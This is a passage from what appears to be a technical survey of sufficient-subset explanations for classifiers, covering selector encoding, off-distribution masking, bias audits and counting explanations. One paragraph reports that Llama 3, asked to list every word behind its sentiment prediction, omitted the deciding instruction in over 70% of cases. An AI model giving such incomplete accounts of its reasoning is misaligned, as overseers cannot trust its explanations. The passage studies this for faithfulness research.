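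The bit that the selector shows matches the label 90% of the time. A network without information about why the selector chose this bit assigns a match a probability of only 70%, because the label depends on the other bit half of the time. EVAL-X scores a selector by the average log probability it assigns to the correct label. This selector scores −0.44, compared with −0.61 for always showing $a$ and −0.69 for always showing $c$. The encoding selector scores highest because it shows a useful value, even though it leaves out the reason for its choice.

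Puli and colleagues prove that only selectors that don't encode can reach the highest possible EVAL-X score. In this example, the maximum is −0.33, which a selector reaches by showing all three bits. A limit on the number of features can prevent any selector from reaching the maximum, and the highest-scoring selector within the limit may then encode.

REAL-X has the same problem. In one experiment, each image had two coloured patches on the left and two animals on the right. The label depended on one of the animals, and the colour determined which one. When REAL-X could select only one patch, it selected the relevant animal and left out the colour on every image in the dataset.

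Puli and colleagues' own score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty for encoding:

$$\text{STRIPE-X} = \text{EVAL-X} - \alpha\, \phi$$

Here φ measures how much the selector's choice reveals about the label beyond the values shown. It is zero exactly when the selector doesn't encode. In the three-bit example φ is about 0.10, so with α = 20, the weight used in the experiments, the score drops from −0.44 to about −2.5. With a large enough weight, every encoding selector scores below every selector that doesn't encode. This guarantee assumes exact probabilities, but in practice learned models estimate both parts of the score, and a large weight magnifies any error in φ.

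They also applied the score to explanations written by Llama 3, a language model from 2024. Each review described a day and a film with one adjective each, and some reviews ended with an instruction to reverse the adjectives. The prompt asked the model to predict the sentiment towards the film and to select every word on which it had based its selection. The model selected the correct adjective but left out the ending that determined which adjective was correct in over 70% of cases. The score was −2.78, far below −0.69, the minimum for an explanation without encoding on this task. The test covers only one older model and one artificial type of review, but explicitly asking for all the relevant words didn't prevent encoding.

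### When the explanation depends on the class

The selection can also leak the answer when the method is given the true label. LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM explain one class at a time, so someone has to choose the class. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) prove in *Don't be fooled* that if the chosen class is the true one, the top-ranked features can predict the label better than the complete input does. This happens because the method gives low ranks to features that count against the class, so the selection leaves them out.

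Their example is a hospital note saying that a patient "denies chest pain". The chance that the patient will return to hospital might be 55% given the full text, but might appear to be 80% if the explanation drops the word "denies".

Using the predicted class instead solves part of the problem, because the selection then depends only on the input and can't add information about the true label on average. But for a particular patient, the selection can still make the predicted class look more likely than it is. Many sufficiency losses have the same tendency, because they reward a high score for one class.

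Jethani and colleagues propose preferring features that keep the probabilities of all classes close to those for the full input. A feature that lowers the probability of the predicted class then also counts as informative. This corrects the one-sided choice of evidence but doesn't rule out encoding. *Don't be fooled* includes REAL-X among the methods that work this way, and REAL-X encoded in Puli and colleagues' experiments.

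### A selector that cannot leak

Oosterhuis and colleagues prevent leakage by restricting the selector's input. Their method, SUWR, starts with every feature hidden. At each step, it uses only the features already revealed to decide whether to stop or reveal more. It never hides a feature it has revealed, so the values of features still hidden at the end can't have influenced the selection.

On the three-input network with binary inputs, such a selector could always reveal feature 3 first. If feature 3 is 1, the prediction is positive and the selector stops. Otherwise it reveals feature 1, and if that is 0, the prediction is negative and it stops. If feature 1 is 1, it also reveals feature 2. The revealed features always determine the prediction, and the selector reveals 1.75 features on average.

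One drawback is that leak-free sets can be larger than abductive explanations. At (1,1,0), the selector reveals all three features, although {1,2} is sufficient, because it had to check feature 3 first to determine that the other two would matter. The selector's first step also can't adapt to the input, so for images it has to choose its first pixels in the same way for every picture, wherever the object is.

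### What a fixed judging network can rule out

A network that was trained before the selector and then frozen can't learn a code in which the position of a selected feature stands for an answer. This rules out the simplest form of encoding, which both networks have to learn. If a verifier also proves that the selected features are sufficient over the whole domain, their values already determine that network's prediction, so the selection can't reveal anything more about it.

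With weaker tests, a frozen network can still respond to patterns that the mask creates. An ordinary classifier has not been trained on images with most of their pixels replaced, so its output on them may be arbitrary. A selector trained on thousands of images can learn which masks produce the desired class, much as Fong and Vedaldi's search found swirls that lowered a score. Training the judging network on random masks reduces this risk, but as the three-bit example shows, a selector can still mask the feature that guided its choice.

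When a network is trained to explain itself, a separate judging network, EVAL-X, can show whether the visible words predict the label, but not whether the self-explaining network relied on them. If that network has learned a code, the sets it selects are sufficient for its second prediction under the replacement rule used in training, but they don't explain how it reached the first. Puli and colleagues' definition still applies if $Y$ is the first prediction. One can then measure whether the network's choice of features reveals anything about that prediction that their values don't.

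## When the test inputs are unlike anything the network was trained on

To test a set of features, a method keeps their actual values, replaces those of the other features, and runs the network on the result. This input may be a photograph with 95% of its pixels greyed out, or a film review with placeholders for most of its words. It is off-distribution, meaning that nothing like it occurs in the training data. The network still outputs a class, but this output may reveal little about how the network reached its answer on the original input.

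### Inputs on which the training data settle nothing

Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal in the training data of the three-input network. Compare that network with another one, whose score is

$$t(x) = \max(0,\; 2x_1 - 1) + x_3 - 0.5$$

This network ignores feature 2. The two networks have the same score whenever $x_1 = x_2$, so they fit such data equally well, however much of it there is. Which one training produces may depend on the random starting weights. Testing {1} with a baseline of zeros means running both networks on (1,0,0), where the original scores −0.5 and the new one scores 0.5. Over the whole domain, the abductive explanations at (1,1,1) are {3} and {1,2} for the original network, and {3} and {1} for the new one.

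The networks differ because one of them ignores feature 2, but they never disagree on realistic inputs.

With images, the replacement can also add new evidence. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) uses the term "missingness bias" for the distortion that blacked-out pixels cause in convolutional networks, which slide filters across the whole image and so can't skip a region. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows photographs that the convolutional network ResNet-50 assigns to plausible but incorrect classes once they are partly masked. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that a fixed replacement value doesn't necessarily remove information, because a model can respond to the pattern of the masked area.

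An unrealistic mix of kept and replaced features can make a set look more or less sufficient than it is. A test that tries only one replacement may pass by luck, so the set comes out too small. A robust test over the whole domain requires the prediction to hold for every completion, including absurd ones, so the set comes out too large. Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024), in *Hard to Explain*, use the example of a decision tree that separates images of the digits 0 and 1. Some pixels may guarantee the answer "0" for every image of either digit, yet fail the robust test because the tree answers "1" when the remaining pixels show part of a cat.

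### Why a search for the smallest set makes this worse

A search tests many mixtures and keeps those that give the wanted output. A 1,024-pixel image has about nine trillion sets of five pixels. If the network gave the wanted class with high confidence on only one in a billion of those mixtures, more than 9,000 sets would still pass. No search tries every set, but one that follows the network's confidence at each step moves towards the ones that pass. As the search shrinks the set, the replacement rule also fills in more of the input, so the mixtures become less like the training data. Bassan and colleagues give this as a reason why methods that look for the smallest set may return insufficient ones.

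The sufficient input subsets (SIS) method from earlier sections is a good case to study, because its authors later used it to argue that the networks are at fault. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, replace each missing feature with its average over the data. They preferred the average to zero because zeros affected the predictions more. The method needs a threshold τ for the network's confidence and works as follows:

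1. Start with all features. Mask the one whose loss lowers the confidence least, then repeat with those that remain until everything is masked.
2. Starting from the fully masked input, restore the features in reverse order, so that the last one masked returns first. Stop when the confidence reaches τ. The restored features are one sufficient subset.
3. Set those features aside and repeat the search on the rest, until the rest no longer reaches τ.

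On the three-input network at (1,1,1), with a baseline of zeros and a small positive threshold for the score, the method returns {3} and {1,2}, and their order depends on how ties are broken. The subsets never share a feature, so the method can miss explanations that overlap. For Greg, the college applicant, it would report the exam with either the earlier application or the work experience, then stop, because nothing else gets him admitted without the exam.

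Carter and colleagues prove that masking any one feature of a subset takes the confidence below τ. This does not rule out a smaller sufficient subset within it, because with a fixed baseline, masking a second feature can bring the confidence back up to τ or higher. The method also needs many runs of the network, about half a million for the first subset of a 1,024-pixel image, although it can process them in batches.

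### Confident with 95% of the image masked

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, applied the method to three convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. They ranked each image's pixels by backward selection (step 1 above), kept the 5% that lasted longest (about 51 pixels), and set the rest to the average value. To people, the remaining pixels looked like scattered coloured dots.

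The networks were slightly more confident on these remnants than on the full images, by 0.012 to 0.035 on average. The table gives their accuracy in per cent. For the last two columns, Carter and colleagues trained new networks only on 5% remnants and tested them on remnants of the same kind.

| Network | Full image | Selected 5% | Random 5% | Retrained, selected 5% | Retrained, random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
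| ResNet20 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 10.0 | 92.5 | 50.3 |
| ResNet18 | 95.2 | 94.8 | 10.1 | 95.0 | 51.3 |
| VGG16 | 93.7 | 93.3 | 10.0 | 92.6 | 53.7 |

Four people tried to classify 100 of the images at three levels of masking. With 5% of the pixels visible, they were right 19.2% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and roughly 94% for people on intact images. Their accuracy rose steadily with the number of visible pixels. They had not practiced on masked images, so people might do better with training, but the low score at 5% shows that those pixels contain no obvious clues to the class.

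Masking pixels one at a time is too slow for the larger photographs of ImageNet, so Carter and colleagues used gradients to rank the pixels and masked them in groups. The network Inception v3 needed only 9% of an image on average to reach 90% confidence, and the pixels it needed were often near the border. In a photograph of a pizza, they followed the edge of the plate and the table, and in one of a traffic light, they were in the sky.

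Carter and colleagues call it *overinterpretation* when a network finds strong evidence for a class in a part of the image that means nothing to people.

### A faulty explanation or a faulty network

Carter and colleagues interpret the subsets as accurate descriptions of faulty networks, which have learned statistical quirks of the dataset instead of what a cat looks like. Alternatively, the networks may use sensible features on intact images, and the search may only have found mixtures of original and replacement pixels on which they wrongly give the prediction it selects for.

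Their main evidence is the retraining. They argue that if the selected pixels meant nothing, a new network could not learn to classify from them. Retraining also worked when one architecture selected the pixels and another learned from them. I don't find this convincing, because of the encoding problem from the previous section. A network that had seen the whole image selected the pixels to support the class it had predicted, so their positions can carry that prediction to a new network of any architecture. The retrained networks were almost exactly as accurate as the original networks, as one would expect if they had learned to recover the original predictions. Random pixels can't carry such a code, and networks trained on them were only about 50% accurate. (Well-chosen pixels could also contain more information about the image itself than random ones, so the accuracy they would allow without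 the code may lie between the two figures.) A network trained on random remnants would provide a better test of the selected ones.

Without retraining, subsets chosen for one network barely transfer to another. One ResNet18 classified images reduced to its own subsets with 94.8% accuracy. Another ResNet18, trained on the same data from different starting weights, classified the same reduced images with 25.8% accuracy. Carter and colleagues conclude that each network relies on different patterns in the data. The drop in accuracy would also happen if the subsets exploited quirks in how one network responds to masked images. Still, 25.8% is well above chance, so the networks share some of the evidence.

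Two remedies, averaging the outputs of several networks and *input dropout*, enlarged the subsets. Input dropout sets a random 20% of the pixels to zero during both training and testing. It lowered accuracy on ordinary test images by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points but raised it by 5 to 6 points on images with noise, blur and other corruptions. Both readings imply that these remedies should enlarge the subsets. A group of networks relies on more patterns than a single network does, but it is also harder to fool, and a network trained with dropout has been trained on images with some missing pixels.

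Another result fits Carter and colleagues' account better. Misclassified images had smaller subsets than correctly classified ones at every threshold, even though the networks were less confident about them. Lower confidence should make it harder to reach the threshold with few pixels. This suggests that subset size is related to how the network processes the intact image.

A more direct check would be to run the same search for a class that the network did not predict. If the search also found a small subset for that class, finding one for the predicted class would be weak evidence about why the network predicted it.

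Evidence from unmasked photographs suggests that networks do rely on backgrounds. *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness* (2022) describes a vision transformer that mistook a lemon for a golf ball because of the grass behind it. Fine-tuning a transformer to give more weight to the foreground and less to the background raised its accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult natural photographs, from 16.0% to 24.1%, while accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images fell from 81.5% to 80.3%. Masking can't explain the improvement, because these photographs weren't masked.

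Both faults seem likely to exist. A sufficient subset correctly describes the network's output on the masked image, but we need further evidence, preferably from unmasked images, to show that the network relies on the same pixels in the intact image.

### How random starting weights get into an explanation

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) studied this problem in text classifiers in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They argue that for a single trained network, the output changed because the features were replaced, and that this effect doesn't need to be separated into parts. They therefore reject a common version of the objection, which is that one can't tell whether a prediction changed because information was missing or because the input looked strange.

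Their own objection is that users expect an explanation to reflect what the network learned from data, but it can also reflect how training was set up. Suppose BERT learns to classify the sentiment of single words, and an explanation compares its output on each word with its output on the placeholder. The placeholder never appeared in this training, so the output on it depends largely on starting weights and training settings, which then influence every explanation.

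To measure how unfamiliar different replacements are, Hase and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa on two datasets, SNLI and SST-2, with ten random seeds each. They removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) and compared the models' accuracy under five rules for replacing them. They removed the same tokens for every rule, so any difference in accuracy came from the rule.

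Replacing the removed tokens with BERT's placeholder worked well, as did blocking the network's attention to them. Setting their internal vectors to zero was up to 10.45 points worse than the placeholder. Filling the gaps with words from a language model and averaging the predictions was often more than 10 points worse than the best rule. Accuracy may be an unfair measure of this last rule, though, because a generated word can look natural and still change the sentence's sentiment, which lowers accuracy without making the input unfamiliar.

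Hase and colleagues address this by adding masked inputs to the training data. Each batch contains every text twice with the same label, once in full and once with only 5% to 50% of its tokens, chosen at random. This *counterfactual training* improved accuracy on masked texts by up to 22.9 points and nearly erased the differences between the rules they retrained with. It lowered accuracy on full texts by 0.7 points on average across six datasets.

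### Better searches and different scores

They also compared ways of searching for the best tokens, allowing each method about 1,000 passes through the network per explanation. Only their *parallel local search* consistently beat random search. It starts from ten random selections of tokens, proposes small changes to each, and keeps a change only if it improves the score. LIME did worse than random search at finding sufficient tokens in nine of ten comparisons.

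The table shows the scores of parallel local search on BERT. "Lost when kept" is how many percentage points confidence falls when only the selected tokens remain, so lower is better. "Lost when removed" is how many points it falls when the selected tokens are removed, so higher is better.

| Dataset | Lost when kept, standard | Lost when kept, masked training | Lost when removed, standard | Lost when removed, masked training |
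|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | −1.7 | 14.2 | 88.0 | 86.2 |
| BoolQ | −1.2 | −3.5 | 72.8 | 47.8 |
| Evidence Inference | −20.8 | −20.3 | 56.3 | 38.7 |
| FEVER | −2.0 | −3.7 | 37.7 | 24.1 |
| MultiRC | −10.2 | −9.8 | 40.0 | 27.0 |

A negative number means that the selected tokens alone gave *more* confidence than the full text, as with the CIFAR-10 remnants. On SNLI, the standard network seemed to need hardly any of the text, but after masked training, even the best selections gave 14 points less confidence than the full text. Hase and colleagues conclude that scores are easier to optimise on unfamiliar inputs because tokens that push the confidence to 0 or 1 are easier to find.

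This holds mainly for removal. On the other four datasets, the sufficiency scores either improved or barely changed. Masked training also produces a different network, so some of the change may reflect what that network learned.

Inputs that are unfamiliar even before any masking can inflate scores. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, trained BERT on Yelp reviews and tested it on film reviews from SST. On a sufficiency scale from 0 to 1, even randomly chosen words scored 0.41 on the film reviews, up from 0.23 on Yelp. They recommend trusting an explanation method on new kinds of text only if it scores higher than randomly chosen words.

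All of these networks are small and old by the standards of 2026. Nobody seems to have repeated Hase and colleagues' comparison on current language models, although the practice they criticised continues. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) tests sufficiency by replacing every token outside the set being tested with a placeholder. A language model that has learned to answer ordinary questions might cope better with gaps than BERT did, or it might guess the missing words, which would make small sets look sufficient for another reason.

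### What the remedies cost

A generative model can replace the removed features with realistic values so that the whole input looks natural. This requires a good model of the data, which is often harder to build than the classifier. Generating the replacements was also so slow that Hase and colleagues left this method out of their masked training. As an earlier section showed, a set of features may then pass the test because it predicts the rest of the input, whether or not the network uses those features.

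For questions in ordinary language, rewriting the question is an alternative to filling the gaps left by deleted words. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) uses an auxiliary language model to delete chosen concepts from a question while preserving all the other information. The result should look much more like a normal question than a row of placeholders does, but the method depends on the auxiliary model deleting the concepts correctly.

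Vision transformers split an image into patches and process them as a set, so one can remove a region by dropping its patches instead of painting over them. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* recommends this to avoid the distortions seen in convolutional networks. In the examples from *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, transformers still classified the photographs correctly when the masked patches were dropped. However, an image with few patches is still unusual, and the method doesn't help explain convolutional networks.

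Training on masked inputs makes the test inputs familiar and only slightly lowers accuracy, but it has to happen before anyone uses the network, because explaining a retrained copy doesn't explain the original. Bassan and colleagues object that random masking may hide critical features and so harm the network, since nothing determines which features to mask or how many. The average accuracy loss of 0.7 points suggests that the harm was slight on Hase and colleagues' datasets. Bassan and colleagues' alternative, sufficient subset training, trains the network to select which features to keep, which reintroduces the risk of encoding.

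A soft mask uses fractional values to fade a feature instead of replacing it, which keeps the input closer to the original. But the network may still recognise a faint object, so fading it doesn't test what happens without it. In text, blending a word's vector with a placeholder's vector also produces a vector that matches no word. Hase and colleagues used only all-or-nothing selections in their gradient search because the final test would use them too.

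### Counting only realistic counterexamples

Instead of changing the replacements or the network, one can change the claim. Let $\pi$ be a detector that outputs 1 for realistic inputs and 0 for all others. Amir and colleagues call a set $S$ sufficient with respect to $\pi$ if

$$\forall z \in \mathbb{F}: \;\; \pi(v_S; z_{\bar S}) = 1 \;\rightarrow\; f(v_S; z_{\bar S}) = f(v)$$

Only realistic completions now count as counterexamples, so the part-cat image is no longer one. Keeping more features can still only narrow the range of completions, so the deletion algorithm can still remove features one at a time.

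However, the detector may be harder to analyse than the classifier. Amir and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, explaining a classifier with a detector is at least as hard as explaining the detector itself. The proof pairs the detector with a trivial classifier that gives the input being explained one label and every other input another. Any other input that the detector accepts is then a counterexample, so the only difficulty is finding out whether one exists.

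The table shows the effect for two simple kinds of classifier when the detector is a neural network. Decision diagrams generalise decision trees. The smallest change is the smallest set of features that, when changed, can alter the prediction.

| Classifier | Task | Without a detector | With a neural detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision diagram | smallest sufficient set | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete |
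| Decision diagram | smallest change | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Linear classifier | smallest sufficient set | polynomial time | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete |
| Linear classifier | smallest change | polynomial time | NP-complete |

Adding a detector makes explanation harder for models that people choose because they are easy to explain. For a neural network classifier, both tasks are already as hard as the right-hand column shows, and a detector doesn't move them into a harder complexity class. One can even merge the classifier and detector into a single network and explain that. However, these are worst-case results for binary features, and a practical verifier would still have to reason about a larger network.

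A more serious problem is that the detector will make mistakes. Absurd inputs that it accepts still count against a set, and if it rejects realistic ones, it excludes genuine counterexamples and the guarantee fails. A solver tends to find the detector's errors because it searches for inputs that the detector accepts and on which the classifier changes its answer, much as a search for small sets finds the classifier's errors.

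For tabular data, known constraints can sometimes replace the learned detector. For example, an applicant's years of work experience can't exceed their age, and a person has only one date of birth. The solver can use these rules alongside the constraints that describe the network. They exclude only inputs known to be impossible, so they can't rule out a genuine counterexample, but they still allow many unlikely inputs.

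In the three-input example, the rule $x_1 = x_2$ excludes the input (1,0,0), which had shown that {1} was not sufficient for the original network. Both networks now have the same explanations at (1,1,1), namely {1}, {2} and {3}, as they should if only realistic inputs matter. But {2} now counts as a complete explanation of a network that ignores feature 2.

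## When a sufficient set omits features the network uses

An explanation can leave out features that the network uses, even when a solver has proven the explanation correct over the whole domain. A feature's absence therefore doesn't show that the network ignores it. In the original three-input network, {3} is a correct explanation at (1,1,1), but it leaves out features 1 and 2, which would keep the prediction positive if feature 3 fell to 0.

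### What one explanation can tell an auditor

This matters most when someone checks a classifier for discrimination. Darwiche and Hirth call a decision biased if changing only *protected* features, such as gender or ethnicity, can change it. A classifier is biased if at least one of its possible decisions is. They prove two results that connect bias to abductive explanations:

- A decision is biased if and only if every one of its explanations contains a protected feature. If some explanation contains none, changing the protected features leaves it intact, and it still guarantees the decision. If every explanation contains one, the unprotected features together are not sufficient, so some change to the protected ones alters the decision.
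- A classifier is biased if and only if some explanation of some decision contains a protected feature. That feature can't be dropped, so there is an input with a different class that matches the rest of the explanation. Giving this input the protected value restores the original class, so the class depends on the protected feature.

Their example is a college that admits applicants who have good grades and meet at least one of three other conditions: they passed the entrance exam, are male, or come from a rich hometown. Lisa has good grades, passed the exam and comes from a rich hometown, so her admission can be explained by grades plus exam or by grades plus hometown. The decision to admit her is unbiased because the first explanation contains no protected feature. The classifier is still biased, as the second explanation shows, because it can admit someone based on hometown, which is protected.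 For example, Nancy and Heather are both women with good grades who failed the exam, but the college admits only Heather because she comes from a rich hometown and Nancy doesn't.

An auditor who sees one explanation can therefore draw only one of two conclusions:

| The explanation shown | This decision | The classifier |
|---|---|---|
| has no protected feature | unbiased | may be biased |
| has a protected feature | may be biased | biased |

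Both rows assume a true abductive explanation over the whole domain. The faster methods for neural networks can return sets with unneeded features, so a protected feature in such a set doesn't prove bias. If the explanation covers only a ball of radius below 1 around the input, a yes-or-no attribute can't change within it, so the attribute's absence from the set doesn't rule out bias. The definition of bias also misses unprotected features that stand in for protected ones, unless the auditor counts those as protected too.

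Whoever runs the tool can hide a protected feature by having the tool try to remove it first. The tool will drop the feature whenever some explanation omits it, so this takes a single query. Finding an explanation that includes the feature is harder, because testing it last doesn't guarantee that the tool will keep it. In the three-input network, if feature 1 is protected and the tool tests the features in the order 2, 3, 1, the result is {3}, even though {1,2} is also an explanation. Deciding whether any explanation contains a given feature is the relevance problem, which Huang and colleagues proved NP-hard even for monotonic classifiers.

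An auditor who can run the classifier can check one decision without an explanation. With three yes-or-no protected features, seven extra runs cover every other combination of their values. Changing the features one at a time is not enough. Bob, another of Darwiche and Hirth's applicants, has good grades, failed the exam, is male and comes from a rich hometown. Changing only his gender or only his hometown leaves him admitted, but changing both gets him rejected.

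### Brain scans and smiles

In *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*, Bharti and colleagues found that sufficient sets omitted features used by two image classifiers. The first, a ResNet18 network that detects haemorrhages in brain CT scans, was trained on 752,803 scans labelled by neuroradiologists. For 20 scans that the network classified as positive, they searched for a sufficient mask, a necessary mask, and a mask that balances sufficiency and necessity using the combined objective.

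In the scans shown, the sufficient mask marked one or two haemorrhages but never all of them, while the necessary mask covered at least part of each. One patient had haemorrhages in both frontal lobes. The sufficient mask marked only those on the left, including one of the larger ones, and the necessary mask marked both sides. This would be expected if any one of several haemorrhages is enough for a positive result. A doctor who assumed the sufficient mask showed everything the network had detected would miss some of the injuries.

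When Bharti and colleagues masked all the marked regions in that patient's scan, the network's output was still about 0.64, the same as its output on the average training image. Their definition of "necessary" requires only that masking the regions return the output to this baseline. With a decision threshold of 0.5, the network would still report a haemorrhage. The experiment therefore shows that the rest of the scan adds little to what an average image provides, but not that the class depends on the marked regions.

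The balanced mask was nearly identical to the necessary one in several scans. Bharti and colleagues' theory may explain why. Suppose a sufficient set stays sufficient when any features are added, and a necessary set also stays necessary. Their union is then both sufficient and necessary. The two sets must overlap, so the union has fewer features than their sizes added together. If the sufficient set lies inside the necessary one, as it roughly did in these scans, the union is just the necessary set.

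They also tested four standard attribution methods: Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP, Guided Grad-CAM and h-Shap, which estimates Shapley values for image regions. They scaled the scores to between 0 and 1 and formed sets from the pixels above a threshold. At thresholds below 0.1, many of the methods produced sufficient sets. Above 0.1, only the sufficient and balanced masks stayed both small and sufficient. None of the four methods found necessary sets.

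Bharti and colleagues describe the sets at low thresholds as smaller than their own masks, but the measure they cite, the negative logarithm of the size, suggests they are larger. That is also more plausible, since a low threshold keeps more pixels. The comparison favours their masks because they optimised those masks for the same quantities they then measured. Even so, the comparison is a good reason not to read a map of importance scores as a list of necessary features.

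The second classifier, also a ResNet18, recognised smiles in a dataset of 30,000 celebrity faces with about 94% accuracy. Here Bharti and colleagues trained one selector for sufficient masks and another for necessary masks, and tested them on 100 smiling faces that the network had classified correctly. The sufficient masks marked only the smile, while the necessary masks also marked other features, mainly the dimples and eyes. Many of the attribution methods again found sufficient sets, but none found necessary ones. The necessary masks even did better on sufficiency than the masks trained for it because they were larger, though their lower size penalty may partly explain their size.

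To illustrate the difference, they used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to redraw parts of the faces:

- When it kept the smile and redrew the rest, the network still predicted a smile.
- When it kept everything except the smile, it drew a new smile, and the prediction again stayed the same.
- When it also had to redraw the dimples and eyes, half of the new faces had no smile, and the network predicted none for them.

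Bharti and colleagues conclude that the features outside the sufficient mask are important too. The redrawn faces are weak evidence for this, because in the second case the network's input included a complete new smile. The diffusion model drew the mouth to match the dimples and eyes, but the classifier may have used only the mouth. A more direct test would put a neutral mouth on a face with smiling eyes. The masks themselves provide somewhat better evidence, since the selectors learned them with average pixel values as replacements.

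### How many explanations one prediction can have

The Republican in Shih and colleagues' example had 30 explanations based on 16 votes, and the number of explanations can grow much faster than the number of features. Suppose a classifier is positive when at least 10 of 20 binary features are 1. If all 20 are 1, any ten of them form an abductive explanation, so the prediction has 184,756 explanations. This is the maximum for 20 features, because no abductive explanation contains another and no larger collection of subsets has that property.

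Models that people consider easy to read have the same problem. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) shows that even a shallow tree can have exponentially many explanations for one input, some of them very different from each other. Keeping only the smallest explanations doesn't solve this, because there can be exponentially many of those too.

For images, the number of sufficient sets depends on how much two sets can overlap and still count separately. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) divided 5,000 ImageNet photographs into 7 by 7 patches and searched for minimal sets of patches that kept at least 90% of the network's confidence. About 30% of the images had more than one set when sets could share at most one patch. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) reports averages of about two sets per image with no shared patches and about five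 with at most one. If both papers had described the same images, the 30% with several sets would need about 14 each to bring the average up to five. Either a minority of images have very many sets, or the two searches differed in ways that affected the counts.

Both counts are probably too low. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* used beam search, which follows only the most promising candidates at each step and can miss valid sets. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) also uses beam search to collect as many sets per image as it can find. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2023) proves that even when one explanation is known, deciding whether the image has a different one is DP-complete, and so at least as hard as any problem in NP.

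### Explanations that repeat each other

Some of these explanations are redundant. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) traces many of them to dependencies between features. In one of its examples, a classifier is positive for anyone who is female or pregnant. For a pregnant woman, "female" and "pregnant" are both abductive explanations. But everyone pregnant in this example is female, so the second explanation applies only to people the first already covers.

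Excluding impossible inputs, such as pregnant men, doesn't remove the repetition and can add to it. Suppose we add a twenty-first feature to the 20 from before, which is 1 exactly when at least ten of the others are, and the classifier uses only this new feature. If all 21 features are 1 and every combination counts as possible, the only explanation is {21}. If we exclude the combinations that break the rule for feature 21, any ten of the other features also guarantee the prediction. It then has 184,757 explanations, and all but {21} consist entirely of features the classifier doesn't use.

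As a remedy, Cooper and Amgoud compare the *coverage* of explanations, meaning the possible inputs that match them. They discard a sufficient set if another sufficient set covers all the same inputs and more. "Female" covers everyone "pregnant" covers, plus women who aren't pregnant, so only "female" remains. Feature 21 covers every input that any ten of the others cover, so only {21} remains. In the three-input network, neither {3} nor {1,2} covers everything the other does, so both correctly remain.

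Coverage measures how general an explanation is, but it doesn't always show which features the classifier uses. In the previous section, $x_1$ and $x_2$ were always equal, so {1} and {2} cover the same inputs, even though one of the networks ignored feature 2. Cooper and Amgoud's strictest version keeps one of the two sets but doesn't specify which, so it could keep the ignored feature.

The rule can also discard the only feature the network uses. Suppose a lender's network uses only an applicant's income band and approves bands 2 and 3. Suppose also that applicants in those bands, and no others, pay a higher tax rate. For someone in band 2, the condition "band 2" covers only that band, while "pays the higher rate" covers both approved bands. The rule therefore keeps the tax rate, which the network does not use, and drops the income band.

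The remedy also makes the search harder, because a solver must both test whether a set is sufficient and rule out every sufficient set with greater coverage. Each candidate needs its own search for counterexamples. Cooper and Amgoud prove that this test is $\Pi_2^P$-complete, comparable in difficulty to finding a smallest robustly sufficient set. Checking only the rows of a dataset is much faster, with a running time quadratic in both the number of rows and the number of features.

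Explanations based on a dataset can contradict each other. Suppose a dataset supports "milks its young" as the explanation for why a mouse is a mammal and "lays eggs" for why an eagle isn't. A platypus does both, so one explanation implies that it is a mammal and the other implies that it isn't.

### Reporting more than one set

The most direct response is to list every explanation. This leaves nothing out, but it takes at least one search per explanation, and a list of 184,756 is too long to read. *One Explanation is Not Enough* makes shorter lists easier to use by organizing them in a *structured attention graph*. The graph's top nodes are minimal sufficient sets of image patches, and the graph shows how different combinations of patches affect the network's confidence.

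A list of explanations can also be reduced to one number per feature, the share of explanations that contain it. In the three-input network, each feature occurs in one of the two explanations, so all three get 0.5, although only feature 3 is sufficient alone. These numbers can mislead an auditor. In another of Darwiche and Hirth's examples, the decision about an applicant called Robin has five explanations. Three include her rich hometown and fewer include her being a first-time applicant, yet the decision is unbiased because two explanations omit the hometown.

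Redundant explanations distort the shares further. In the example with 21 features, each of the 20 ignored features occurs in about half of the explanations, while the only feature the classifier uses occurs in one out of 184,757. Collecting explanations by running the deletion algorithm in random orders avoids having to list them all, but it changes the shares. In the three-input network, it returns {3} twice as often as {1,2}.

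Darwiche and Hirth propose a single formula, the *complete reason*, which joins all the explanations with "or". For Greg, the complete reason is that he passed the exam and either had applied before or has work experience. The formula can be short even when the list of explanations is very long. For example, the 184,756 explanations reduce to "at least 10 of these 20 features are 1". *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) recommends complete reasons for bias audits because listing the explanations is often impractical.

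To compute the formula, one first compiles the classifier into a circuit that branches on one feature at a time. With binary inputs, the three-input network is positive when

$$(x_3 \wedge \text{true}) \;\vee\; (\neg x_3 \wedge x_1 \wedge x_2)$$

Two steps then produce the complete reason:

1. Wherever the circuit branches on a feature, add a case that requires the conditions of both branches and so holds whatever the feature's value. Here that case is $x_1 \wedge x_2$.
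2. Delete every case that requires a value the actual input doesn't have. At (1,1,1), this removes the case with $\neg x_3$.

The result is $x_3 \vee (x_1 \wedge x_2)$, which contains both explanations. Without the first step, only $x_3$ would remain. To check the decision for bias, one replaces every unprotected feature in the formula with "true". The decision is unbiased if the new formula is always true. If only feature 3 is protected, the new formula is "$x_3$ or true", so the decision is unbiased. If features 1 and 3 are both protected, it is "$x_3$ or $x_1$", which is false when both are 0, so the decision is biased.

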